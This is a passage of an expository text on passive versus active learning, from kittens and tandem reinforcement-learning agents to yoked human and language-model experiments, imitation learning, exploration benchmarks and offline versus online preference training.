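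Boredom is harder to rule out. In 1988, Walk and colleagues had some passive kittens watch toy cars race round a track. These kittens learned to see the drop, while kittens with similar exposure to light but nothing interesting to look at did not. Walk and colleagues concluded that the passive kittens in the original experiment had probably failed because they weren't paying attention, rather than because they lacked movement. But the kittens watching toy cars would also have moved their heads a lot, so they weren't entirely passive.

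The carousel may also have taught the passive kittens that moving their legs had no effect on what they saw. Hein's group found that kittens that had ridden first took longer to learn a simple visual response once they could walk. In related experiments, people had to adapt to lenses that shifted or distorted what they saw. By the late 1970s, most researchers in that field thought that moving oneself helps but isn't essential.

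### Two networks and one stream of data

Software allows a stricter version of the experiment, because two neural networks can train on exactly the same data and boredom can't affect the result. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, based their experiment on the one with kittens. They called it *tandem* learning, as on a tandem bicycle, where both riders travel the same route but only the front rider steers.

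Both agents used Double DQN, a version of DQN that chooses the best next action with one network and estimates its value with a slightly older copy, which reduces overestimates. They had the same design but started with different random weights. The active agent took 200 million steps in an Atari game and kept the latest million in a store. Both agents trained on the same batches from this store, in the same order. The passive agent played only in tests and didn't train on those games.

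Across 57 Atari games, the passive agent usually failed to learn well from the same data that its partner learned well from. Ostrovski and colleagues also found this in smaller games, in simple control tasks and with a different type of agent. Fujimoto and colleagues had already seen it with a simulated robot.

The two networks gave similar values to the actions that the active agent preferred, but agreed less about the others. After 100 million steps, they preferred different actions in more than 75% of states on average. In about 12 of the games, the passive agent strongly overestimated the values of some actions, and its estimates kept rising during training.

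A small example shows how equal data can have such unequal effects. Suppose an agent can go left for a reward of 5, or choose the middle or the right for a reward of 3. The actor and the watcher start with different guesses, and each replaces a guess with the true reward when it sees one:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Actor's first guesses | 4 | 6 | 2 |
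| Watcher's first guesses | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Actor after two tries | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Watcher after the same two tries | 5 | 3 | 6 |

The actor overestimates the middle, tries it and gets less than it expected. It then tries the left and stays there. The watcher also learns what the middle and left are worth, but it overestimates the right, which the actor has no reason to try. In a test, the watcher goes right and gets 3. If the watcher had been in control, it would have tried the right first and corrected its mistake.

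### Bootstrapping, data and the network

An actor that sometimes moved at random would eventually go right, and a watcher with a table would then recover. Ostrovski and colleagues therefore asked why the problem is so severe and lasting with neural networks. They tested three possible causes, mostly on four games.

They began with bootstrapping. A passive agent normally calculates its targets from its own networks, marked $P$ here:

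$$r + \gamma\, \bar{Q}_P\left(s', \arg\max_{a'} Q_P(s',a')\right)$$

The expression $\arg\max$ picks the action with the highest value, and $\bar{Q}$ is the older copy of the network. In the test, the passive agent used the active agent's networks instead:

$$r + \gamma\, \bar{Q}_A\left(s', \arg\max_{a'} Q_A(s',a')\right)$$

Both agents now trained on the same situations and towards the same target values. The passive agent no longer overestimated values compared with the active one, but the gap in their scores shrank only a little. The passive agent still learned well only in the easiest games. Bootstrapping therefore makes the errors larger but is not their main source.

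The choice of data mattered more. The passive agent's score came closer to the active agent's when the active agent made more random moves. An agent that moves at random on 1% of steps and has 18 possible actions takes each action it doesn't prefer only about once in 1,800 steps. If the passive agent prefers one of those actions, it sees little data that could correct that preference. Randomness in the game itself, which sometimes repeated the previous action whatever the agent chose, made no substantial difference.

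A larger store of past steps mostly delayed the passive agent's failure. Agarwal and colleagues reported good offline results on Atari in 2020, but their agents learned from entire training runs. Ostrovski and colleagues suspect that this much larger record explains why those agents did better than their own passive agent, which normally learned from only the latest million steps.

More training on the same data made the passive agent worse, so too little training didn't cause the gap between the agents. On small control tasks, wider networks reduced the gap and deeper ones increased it. In Atari, Ostrovski and colleagues had the passive agent share some of the active agent's five layers and train only the rest. It played as well as the active agent when it trained only the last layer, and the more layers it trained itself, the worse it played.

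They take this as a hint that a flexible network guesses wrongly about cases that narrow data doesn't cover, which is the extrapolation error described earlier, and that borrowed layers reduce this error by making the network less flexible. The evidence is indirect, because the borrowed layers also contain what the active agent learned about the game by playing it.

In another test, the passive agent learned to copy the active agent's values for every action in the recorded states. This greatly reduced the gap and closed it in some games but not all. Even a small copying error can change a move and lead to a state that the record doesn't cover.

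### A good player that stops practising

A watcher that starts with random weights has to learn the whole game. To test whether a watcher could at least keep a skill it already had, Ostrovski and colleagues used a *forked* tandem. They trained one agent normally, then copied it. The original kept playing with its weights frozen, while the copy kept learning from the original's games.

The copy's play got worse quickly in all but the easiest games, even though training on data from the policy it starts with seems ideal. Its play held up somewhat longer when it trained on a frozen store of the last million steps, which came from many slightly different versions of the original. It also helped when the original made more random moves.

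The copy's play also collapsed when it used SARSA, and even when it learned directly from observed returns without bootstrapping, which shows that Q-learning's maximum over actions wasn't the only problem. In that last test, its predictions for the recorded behaviour became accurate, so it succeeded at the textbook passive learner's job of evaluating a fixed policy. But it misjudged moves that the original rarely made, and it chose such a move whenever its estimate of that move's value was too high.

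*An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL* (2022) repeated both kinds of tandem experiment on Atari, and the passive agent again tended to do worse. In the forked version, however, agents that learned from observed returns declined less than Q-learning agents on most games, as did agents that estimated the value of the recorded behaviour instead of the best action. Taking the maximum over actions may therefore contribute more to the decline than Ostrovski and colleagues' results suggest.

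These experiments used ordinary learning algorithms, without the pessimism that offline methods add. Ostrovski and colleagues conjecture that deep reinforcement learning is unstable on almost any fixed dataset unless something strongly constrains the network. Having the network generate some of its own data is one such constraint, but a penalty on actions that rarely appear in the data might also work.

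### How much experience of its own a learner needs

Ostrovski and colleagues also let the passive agent play, stored its data separately, and trained it on a mix of its own data and the active agent's. The gap between the two agents became much smaller when 10 to 20% of the mix was the passive agent's own data, and disappeared when half of it was.

This test is no longer strictly yoked, because the passive agent trains on data that its partner never sees. Some of the improvement could come from the extra variety. Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024), in *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration*, removed this difference by putting all the data into one store and training both agents on the same batches. One agent played 90% of the episodes and the other 10%.

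Across 55 Atari games, the agent that had played 10% of the episodes did clearly worse than the other agent, and four simulated robot tasks showed the same pattern. Coverage can't explain this, because both agents had the same data and differed only in how much of it came from their own behaviour. The gap shrank as the weaker agent's share grew, and at 50% the agents have the same role, so neither has an advantage.

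One common exploration method trains a group of agents that take turns playing whole episodes and share their data. With ten agents, each generates only a tenth of the data it learns from. Lin and colleagues found that the group's members did worse individually than a single agent with the same total amount of data in most Atari games and in three of the four robot tasks. The group could often make up for this by voting on each move or averaging its members' actions. Earlier researchers often reported only the group's combined score, which may be why they missed the problem.

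Lin and colleagues also tried drawing at least half of each member's training data from its own episodes. This didn't help, presumably because repeating the same few episodes doesn't reveal new mistakes. Larger stores of training data helped on some robot tasks but not consistently on Atari. Training each member to also predict the other members' values worked better.

### Watchers that learn a model of the world

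An agent that learns how the world works might depend less on who collected its data, since the facts are the same for everyone. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 31 tasks, including simulated walking, handling objects and simple video games. The agents used DreamerV3, which learns a model of the world and trains its policy on experience generated by that model. One watcher received the active agent's training batches in their original order, and another could use the active agent's whole record from the start.

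Both watchers generally did worse than the active agent. In a maze where a ball had to reach a goal, only the active agent succeeded. Places along its path had typically come up 650 times in the record, compared with 54.5 and 37 times for places along the two watchers' paths, which went through less familiar parts of the maze. At one point, the model of the watcher with the whole record showed the ball near the goal when it was far away.

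The explanation resembles the small example with three rewards. The active agent's policy exploits its model's mistakes, but the agent then acts on that policy and adds the results to its data. A watcher's policy exploits different mistakes, which no one checks. In a test, one bad move takes the watcher somewhere unfamiliar, where its model is less accurate and its next move is likely to be worse.

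Chen and colleagues gave one watcher the active agent's model at every stage of training and let it learn only the policy. The watcher performed nearly as well as the active agent on a hopping task, but much worse with a four-legged robot. A shared model isn't always enough if the watcher can't test its policy's plans by acting.

They also tested how different a watcher has to be for this to happen. They started the watcher with the active agent's weights, mixed with a small share of other random weights, and trained it on the same batches. Even a small difference in starting weights eventually led to a large difference in performance, although they ran each setting only once.

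If the watcher and the active agent had the same starting weights and all later random numbers were identical, the watcher would make the same updates and play just as well without ever acting. In these experiments, then, acting matters because it gives an agent data relevant to its own mistakes, which a watcher lacks. The forked copies also fit this explanation. They started out identical to the original, but their policies changed as they learned, while the original kept producing the same kind of data.

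Watching also had advantages. The watcher with the whole record often learned faster at first, because it saw successful attempts from the start. In the video game Space Invaders, it did well without any data of its own. On most other tasks, it needed some self-generated data, and adding 10% at regular intervals was usually enough for it to match the active agent. Adding only 1% sometimes made its training less stable.

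A more selective rule let the watcher collect data only when its model predicted its own test episodes much less accurately than the recorded ones. It then needed 5.67% on average, ranging from none to about 20% across tasks. These figures exclude the test episodes, which also require acting in the environment.

More varied data could partly make up for a watcher's lack of control over the actions. Chen and colleagues had an active agent seek out situations that its model couldn't yet predict, while it trained a separate policy for the task. Watchers given the full record of the agent's experience generally did better than that policy. On hard tasks, though, the record contained too little about the task itself, and an agent that pursued the ordinary reward did much better. Rewarding the active agent partly for the task and partly for exploring gave the watchers a more useful record.

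### People who test a machine

Like networks, people can be yoked, and they can also report what they have understood. Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, gave 306 adults a simulated machine and four objects, some of which were "nexioms" that could switch the machine on. Under a *disjunctive* rule, any one nexiom was enough, while under a *conjunctive* rule, all the nexioms had to be on the machine together. The participants had to work out which objects were nexioms and which rule applied.

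The conjunctive rule is harder to discover. Suppose there are two nexioms and someone tests the four objects one at a time. If the rule is disjunctive, two objects switch the machine on and two don't, which answers both questions. If the rule is conjunctive, no object switches the machine on, and 11 combinations of two or more objects are still possible. In earlier studies, adults who only watched a few demonstrations did badly on conjunctive rules, and Samiei and colleagues wanted to know whether watching was the reason.

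They divided the participants into three groups of 102, with half of each group facing each rule. Explorers chose their own tests and decided when to stop. Each observer saw the tests and results of one explorer. Each "proposer" also had an explorer as a partner and planned tests as an explorer would, but received the results of the partner's tests instead. These are the shares of correct answers under the conjunctive rule:

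| Group | Identified exactly the right objects | Chose the right rule |
|---|---|---|
| Explorers | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Observers | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Proposers | 0.12 | 0.57 |

With 51 people in each of these groups, chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference between explorers and observers in identifying objects. The difference between them in choosing the rule is small and could well be chance. The proposers learned little about the rule, since guessing between the two rules would give 0.5. Under the disjunctive rule, all the groups generally did better, and the explorers still did best.

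Samiei and colleagues conclude that active learning helps when people see the results of the tests they chose themselves. The proposers' score supports this, but control can't be the whole explanation. Observers and proposers had equally little control over the evidence, so they should have done about equally well if only control mattered. Planning one test and then seeing the result of another seems to have hurt the proposers' learning. They may have connected the result with the wrong test, or been too busy planning to study what their partner had done.

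The observers' disadvantage also has several possible explanations. They had nothing to do between tests, so they may have paid less attention, like the kittens without toy cars. Each explorer ran tests that addressed their own doubts and stopped when satisfied, so an observer with a different theory might have needed one more test. A perfect reasoner would have learned the same in either role, because explorers and observers saw the same tests and results.

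Samiei and colleagues gave the same task to six language models, which chose their own tests. Each model had 24 trials per rule, with two nexioms among the four objects. The table shows how often the models and the human explorers got both the objects and the rule right:

| | Conjunctive rule | Disjunctive rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 (92%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 (63%) | 23 of 24 (96%) |
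| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 (42%) | 19 of 24 (79%) |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 8 of 24 (33%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 (25%) | 18 of 24 (75%) |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1 of 24 (4%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |
| Human explorers | 34 of 51 (67%) | 48 of 51 (94%) |

GPT-5 did better than the average person under both rules, while the other five models did worse than people under the conjunctive rule. Samiei and colleagues stress that even strong models generally scored below the "top" people, but the researchers had selected those people for their perfect scores, so no model could have beaten them. The models are also older, so the results are a poor guide to what current ones can do.

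DeepSeek Reasoner solved every disjunctive trial but only a third of the conjunctive ones, so being able to choose its tests didn't guarantee it would find the answer. Samiei and colleagues write that language models don't consistently gain from choosing their tests, but they report no trials in which a model only watched, which would be needed to tell whether choosing helped. It would be easy to run a yoked version, in which each model is given the record of another model's tests and asked the same questions.

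## Learning how to act and experiment by watching others

The watchers in yoked experiments use someone else's experience to work out values or rules for themselves. A learner can also skip that step and simply copy what the other agent does. In *behavioural cloning*, it treats the record of an expert as a list of examples, each with a state and the action the expert took there. It then looks for the policy that makes those actions most probable:

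$$\max_{\pi} \sum_{(s,a)} \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

The method needs no rewards or value estimates, so the learner can't be misled by overestimating the value of an action missing from the record. But the method has problems once the learner makes a mistake.

### How copying errors build up

On the small board, an expert who starts at (1,1) and follows the best policy never visits (3,1). Suppose a learner copying the expert slips into (2,1), as the expert sometimes does, and then wrongly moves right. It will probably land on (3,1), where it has no example to follow and must guess. If it guesses up, it walks past the bad exit, whereas the expert would have turned back.

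Around 1990, Dean Pomerleau trained a neural network called ALVINN to steer a van by copying a human driver. Good drivers stay in their lane, so recordings of their driving rarely show how to get back into it. Pomerleau therefore added altered camera images to the training data, showing the road as if the van had drifted, along with the steering that would correct the drift.

The damage grows quickly with the length of the task. Suppose a copier has a 0.1% chance of a mistake on each step, and after its first mistake it loses 1 point on every step until the end. It then loses 4.9 points on average in a task of 100 steps and 18.8 in a task of 200, nearly four times as many, because the longer task gives it more chances to make a mistake and more steps on which to lose points afterward. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved a general bound in 2010. If a task has $T$ steps, the loss on each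 step is at most 1, and the copier errs with probability $\epsilon$ in the states that the expert visits, then its expected total loss exceeds the expert's by at most $T^2\epsilon$.

A year later, Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy, *DAgger* (dataset aggregation). The learner acts, the expert says what they would have done in each state the learner reached, and the learner adds these answers to its data and trains again. After several rounds, the data include the states that the learner's mistakes lead to. The learner then loses at most about $uT\epsilon$ more points than the expert, where $\epsilon$ is its error rate in the states it reaches and $u$ is the most points that one mistake can lose if the expert takes over afterwards. If each mistake in the example loses 2 points before the learner is back on course, the learner loses 0.2 points over 100 steps and 0.4 over 200.

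DAgger makes the learner active, because the learner's own choices determine which states it sees. It also requires an expert who is available to correct the learner. The people who took over from the grocery-stocking robots gave this kind of correction. DAgger loses its advantage if mistakes are irreversible, because $u$ can then be as large as $T$.

Later work has changed the picture in both directions. In 2024, Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra showed that plain copying doesn't have to suffer quadratic growth. The bound $T^2\epsilon$ grows that fast only if $\epsilon$ stays the same as tasks get longer, but longer demonstrations also contain more examples. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same state, they proved a bound of the order

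$$\frac{R \log |\Pi|}{n}$$

where $R$ is the largest possible total reward, $n$ is the number of demonstrations, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner considers, one of which must be the expert's. With a million candidates and 1,000 demonstrations, the copier loses about 1.4% of the largest possible reward, ignoring constants, however long the task is. If rewards are at most 1 per step, that is linear growth, the same as with DAgger. But if every step needs a separate rule, $\log|\Pi|$ itself grows with $T$ and the quadratic growth returns.

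In 2025, Max Simchowitz, Daniel Pfrommer and Ali Jadbabaie found a much worse case, in which actions are continuous, like the forces in a robot's joints. A copier's error can then grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the expert acts smoothly and the system damps out small disturbances by itself. The copier can avoid this if the demonstrations are varied enough, or if it uses a more complicated policy, such as one that commits to several actions at a time.

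### What watching can't reveal about causes

A learner that copies an expert may need to know why the expert's actions worked when it faces a new situation. Suppose a learner watches three lamps, A, B and C, each of which is on half the time. A and B match 90% of the time, as do B and C, while A and C match 82% of the time. The learner wants C to be on and can press a switch on A or on B.

Three mechanisms fit what it has seen. A may control B, which controls C. B may control both of the others. Or C may control B, which controls A. In each case, a controlled lamp copies its controller 90% of the time. All three mechanisms give every combination of lamps exactly the same probability, so the learner could watch forever without telling them apart. Pressing the switches does tell them apart:

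| Mechanism | C is on when A happens to be on | C is on after someone switches A on | C is on after someone switches B on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A → B → C | 82% | 82% | 90% |
| A ← B → C | 82% | 50% | 90% |
| A ← B ← C | 82% | 50% | 50% |

Watching gives the learner $P(C \mid A)$, but to choose a switch the learner needs $P(C \mid do(A))$, where *do* marks an intervention that sets A regardless of its usual causes. Watching does rule out some mechanisms. For example, if A and C went on and off independently and together controlled B, A and C would match only half the time.

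The learner can get this information without pressing the switches itself. If it watches someone else press them at random, it sees the results of an experiment. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, point out that experimental data in a scientific paper are still experimental for someone who only reads the paper. They asked whether a learner could also gain a more general ability from such records, the ability to run its own experiments.

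### Learning to experiment from recordings

In their argument, an expert faces many systems, each with different causal links. In every one, the expert first sets each variable in turn and sees what changes, then uses the results to reach a goal. The experiments follow a fixed sequence, which is easy to copy. A learner that carries out the same sequence on a new system gets the information the expert would have had. It then has to use those results to choose a good action, as the expert did in the recordings. Nothing rules this out in principle, provided the learner can act on the new system.

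The recordings also have to show the expert finding out how the lamps work. If the expert already knew, the recordings would show the expert pressing the right switch every time, without experimenting first. A learner that copies the expert would have no way of knowing which switch to press in a new room.

Lampinen and colleagues tested the argument with systems of five variables, A to E. The links and their strengths changed from one episode to the next. The agent had five steps to experiment and then had to make one chosen variable as large as possible. It trained only by copying an expert that did this optimally. In the recordings of the expert, D never influenced E, even indirectly, though a shared cause could make the two correlated. In the test, the strongest influence on E ran through D.

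The agent still earned close to the best possible reward, although it had never seen a case where changing D affected E. It could not transfer what it knew about other pairs, because each variable had its own place in the input and its own action. Its choices matched the expert's much better than those of simpler rules, such as repeating whichever experiment gave the highest value or relying on correlations. In a follow-up, the agent had to intervene at test time because observing alone wasn't enough.

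Another test used ten variables, of which only five mattered in any episode. A cue marked those five, and the expert experimented only on them. The agent learned to do the same, trying each relevant variable once, even for sets of five that had never appeared in the recordings, so it had learned more than a fixed list of moves.

A harder task used images of objects that differed in colour, shape and texture. In each episode, the agent got a reward for picking up the object that was unique in one of these features, but it wasn't told which feature. It could first change objects with a "magic wand" and see which unique object earned a reward. Agents learned and generalised better if they also had to predict short explanations in the training data, such as a statement that shape was the relevant feature.

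Explanations could even give agents information about causes that nobody could have recovered from the actions and rewards alone. In one set of recordings, the rewarded object was always unique in colour, shape and texture at once. In a later test, which involved no experiments by the agent, no single object was unique in all three. Agents that had learned to predict explanations about shape chose by shape, and those that had learned to predict explanations about texture chose by texture.

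Lampinen and colleagues then turned the task into text and gave it to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict the next word. The prompt contained four worked examples, in which only two of the three features ever mattered. The model could find and use the third feature only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. The researchers had picked examples that worked well on the two familiar features, so the result shows what the model could do with a good prompt.

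Lampinen and colleagues note that their systems were small and had no feedback loops, that few experiments were possible, and that the agents had exactly the right inputs and actions for the task. The agents also had an unlimited supply of recordings. The researchers don't claim that passive learning is as good as active learning, and they still expect active training to give more robust strategies.

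Everyday recordings may also leave out experiments. In *Clearing the Fog*, Guan, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked at records of people buying things in WebShop, a simulated online shop. Only about 0.1% of the actions were exploratory, such as going back or looking at the next page of results. A small language model trained only to copy these records never explored, and further training by reinforcement raised the share of exploratory actions to at most about 1%. Guan and colleagues therefore had a stronger model, GPT-4o, produce recordings that kept useful detours. Training on these recordings, followed by further training on when a detour helps, raised success by 10 to 15% on average over competing methods.

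### How well language models explore

Language models have read countless descriptions of experiments, so they might be expected to explore well without special training. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Space*, put six models into simulated homes with three rooms and 12 objects. A model could turn, look and walk to objects, and it decided when it had seen enough. It then answered questions about the layout. In a second condition, it received the record of a simple scripted explorer instead. The scores are percentages:

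| Model | Text: scripted record | Text: own exploration | Images: scripted record | Images: own exploration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90.4 | 72.0 | 57.1 | 46.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5 | 81.5 | 60.5 | 57.3 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 73.6 | 65.9 | 43.1 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-VL | 45.6 | 36.8 | 24.9 | 21.3 |
| InternVL-3.5 | 37.4 | 30.6 | not tested | not tested |
| GLM-4.6V | 23.4 | 16.8 | 16.7 | 14.4 |

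Every model did better with the script's record than with its own, which means that these models explored worse than a short program. This doesn't contradict the yoked experiments, because here the two records were different. GPT-5.2 tended to rush through each new door before it had finished exploring the room, and it often stopped too early. The script for the image version needed about nine steps, while the models took between 13.6 and 19.6. Three people who explored the same kind of homes scored 96.4% with images and 86.7% with text.

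An agent can also finish its task without learning much about its surroundings. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?*, gave agents tasks in text-based games and then quizzed them about the game world. GPT-5.1 completed 69% of the tasks but answered only 50% of the questions correctly. Its accuracy was 63% on where things were and 36% on hidden properties, such as whether a box was locked, which an agent can discover only by trying to open it. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a lack of exploration, since agents usually learn to finish tasks in as few steps as possible.

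The quiz can't fully support that diagnosis. If an agent had never had the chance to learn a fact, the correct answer was that the question couldn't be answered. So an agent could explore very little and still do well by recognising what it didn't know. This may be why Qwen3-32B, which completed only 34% of the errands, scored 59% on the quiz and beat GPT-5.1.

In *Evaluating Inquiry Learning in LLM-Based Agents*, Knežević, Neshaei and colleagues (2026) asked models to discover an equation by choosing values for its variables and seeing the result. Without examples or guidance, the best model, GPT-4o, found 16% of the equations. In a sample of runs by three of the other models, only 22% of experiments changed one variable at a time, which is the surest way to see what each variable does. Guidance raised this to 92%, but Llama 3.3 70B, the best model with guidance, still found only 25% of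 the equations, so better experiments alone evidently weren't enough for these models. The study appeared in October 2026, but all seven models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

Newer models do much better, at least when the rules stay fixed. *ExplorationBench* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten systems on an invented programming language with a misleading manual; for instance, a command to print 100 printed 127. The systems ran test programs in four rounds and then wrote new programs without further testing. In their best of three attempts, Claude Opus 5's score rose from 4% to 89% and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 11% to 88%. No system scored above 11% when it had the same number of turns to think but saw no results.

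*ExplorationBench* also comes close to a yoked experiment on language models. Each system again received the test programs from its own best attempt, one after another, with the same results, but couldn't choose what to try. Nine of the ten systems did worse, and the median score fell from 67% to 41%. In a second invented world, based on logical proofs, choosing the tests made no difference.

The fall from 67% to 41% probably exaggerates the benefit of choosing experiments, because it compares the best of three attempts with a single replay. Scores varied widely between attempts by the same system, from 6% to 79% for Kimi K3. If each system's three attempts are averaged first, the median is 43%, barely above the 41% for the replays. But the replays had an advantage, because they used the experiments from the best attempt, so choosing may still have helped somewhat.

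The change since mid-2026 is clearest on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games in which players have to discover the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *Results* list GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in July and GPT-6 at 99.95% in September. Part of the rise comes from the test set-up. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own written notes, and 99.9% when it could also keep its earlier reasoning. OpenAI reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that similar settings had tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. But even 62.7% is far above GPT-5.6's score.

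GPT-6 Astra also needed little experience. With its reasoning kept, it used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels. So the best models no longer generally explore these games inefficiently, as GPT-5.2 did. But the games are predictable, and their rules don't change during play.

Wang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *AdaExploreBench*, changed the rules without warning. An agent had to choose the right one of four actions in case after case, for example in finance or health care, and could test invented cases to find the hidden rule. Partway through, one relevant factor gave way to another, and a second factor began to have the opposite effect. On a scale where random choices score 0 and perfect ones 100, the eight models scored as follows:

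| Model | Score | Invented cases tested |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.3 | 88 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9 | 99 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 52.9 | 113 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 37.7 | 42 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.1 | 23 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 20.6 | 13 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 12.3 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1 | 5 |

When the models were forced to test more cases, their average score fell by 2 points. Letting them keep the earlier real cases in view raised it by 9.4 points. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models reason well from good evidence but often choose uninformative tests, though they didn't directly measure the quality of the tests.

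Scores dropped as soon as the rule changed, and none of the six stronger models had fully recovered by the end. An agent can detect such a change by repeating an old test and comparing the results. Models that did well were more likely to notice the change in episodes where they repeated more tests, but they also had to interpret the results correctly. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash repeated 16 tests per episode on average and Gemini 3.8 Flash only 10, yet Gemini identified what had changed more accurately.

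## Training language models on recorded answers and on their own

The language models in these tests explored after training, but training itself can also be passive or active. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus everything it has written so far, and an action is the next *token*, a word or part of a word. The policy assigns a probability to every possible next token, and therefore to every complete answer. If the model only writes text, the effect of each action is already known, because the new token is added to the end of the text. The model has to learn which answers are good.

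A language model first learns to predict a huge collection of text. Developers then train it to follow instructions, suit people's preferences and solve problems. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the methods for this second stage by who wrote the answers. Off-policy training uses answers from people, other models or earlier versions of the same model, while on-policy training uses answers that the current model has just written. In research on preferences, off-policy training is usually also offline, and on-policy training is usually also online. Here, "offline" therefore means training on a fixed set of recorded answers, and "online" means training on the model's own fresh ones.

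### Learning from comparisons

People find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to give each a score. Preference training therefore usually assumes the Bradley-Terry model, in which every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The judge picks the better answer 73% of the time when the rewards differ by one point, and 95% of the time when they differ by three.

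The aim is a policy that earns a high reward without drifting too far from the model it started as, the reference model $\pi_{ref}$. Researchers measure the drift by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two policies are identical and grows as they give different answers. If each unit of drift costs $\beta$, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{ref}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

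where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The older way to find this policy is to train a reward model on the comparisons and then use reinforcement learning to maximise its scores.

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the reward model. Solving the equation for the reward gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{ref}) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The last term is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when a judge compares them. The policy's own probabilities can therefore take the place of the reward, and the loss for a better answer $y_w$ and a worse answer $y_l$ is

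$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

averaged over all the recorded pairs. Suppose $\beta$ = 0.1, and training doubles the probability of the better answer and halves that of the worse one. The expression in the large brackets goes from 0 to 0.1 × ln 4 = 0.14, and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.626.

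But the loss depends only on the ratio between the two changes, so it would fall just as much if the better answer became half as likely and the worse one an eighth as likely. The lost probability then has to go to other answers, and the record may contain no evidence about whether those are good. Offline learners in general have this problem with actions missing from their data.

DPO can also train a model on its own new answers. In each round, the current model writes two answers to each prompt, a judge picks the better one, and the model trains on these pairs with the same loss. If probability has moved to bad answers, they will soon appear among the model's samples, and the judge can reject them. The judge is usually another model, because people are too slow and expensive to compare new answers in every round.

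### Testing five explanations

In 2024, researchers didn't know whether training a language model on its own fresh answers was worth the extra work. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, compared this approach on four public datasets with training on recorded answers. The datasets covered summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. They trained the models with the IPO loss, which compares the same two ratios as DPO.

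A large model chose the better answer in each recorded pair, in place of human judges. The offline learner trained directly on these pairs. The online learner used the same pairs to train a smaller judge model, which then compared the learner's own answers. The online learner therefore started with no more information about the large model's preferences than the offline learner did.

Tang and colleagues gave both learners the same budget of drift from the starting model. As each learner drifted, its answers first improved and then got worse. At equal drift, the online learner generally did better, and its best result was higher on all four datasets, even though the researchers had tried many settings for the offline learner and only one for the online learner. The difference was larger for summaries and helpfulness than for the other two. They then tested five possible explanations:

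| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online data are more varied | Train offline on all the answers from an online run, in random order | Little improvement, except on general chat |
| The recorded answers are too poor | Train offline on answers from the finished online model | Results stayed poor |
| Offline learners are worse at telling good answers from bad | Check whether models that pick the better answer more accurately also write better | Almost no connection |
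| The loss suits recorded data badly | Only imitate the better answer of each pair | The gap remained, except on general chat |
| The models are too small | Use models with up to 11 billion parameters instead of 770 million | The gap shrank, but slowly |

The random-order test resembles the tandem experiments, which Tang and colleagues name as their inspiration. In the original order, the offline learner would have repeated the online run exactly, because it started with the same weights. Shuffling the order completely hurt performance, but shuffling it slightly did not. A comparison therefore seems most useful when it is between answers the model might give at that point in its training.

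However, variety can't be ruled out in general. When the models were trained only to imitate the better answers, the shuffled data worked about as well as online training. With larger models, the shuffled data also closed much of the gap on two of the three datasets tested.

Surprisingly, the offline learner ended up far worse than the model that had written its data. Recorded pairs worked best when at least one of the two answers came from the starting model, so the answers' similarity to what the learner would write mattered more than their quality. Offline training also lowered the probability of the better recorded answers more than online training did, which is the weakness of the loss described above.

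### How one round can improve the next

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation of the advantage. Earlier theory treated coverage as a fixed property of the data. But coverage changes during on-policy training, because each round moves the model closer to the target policy, so its next answers contain more information about that target.

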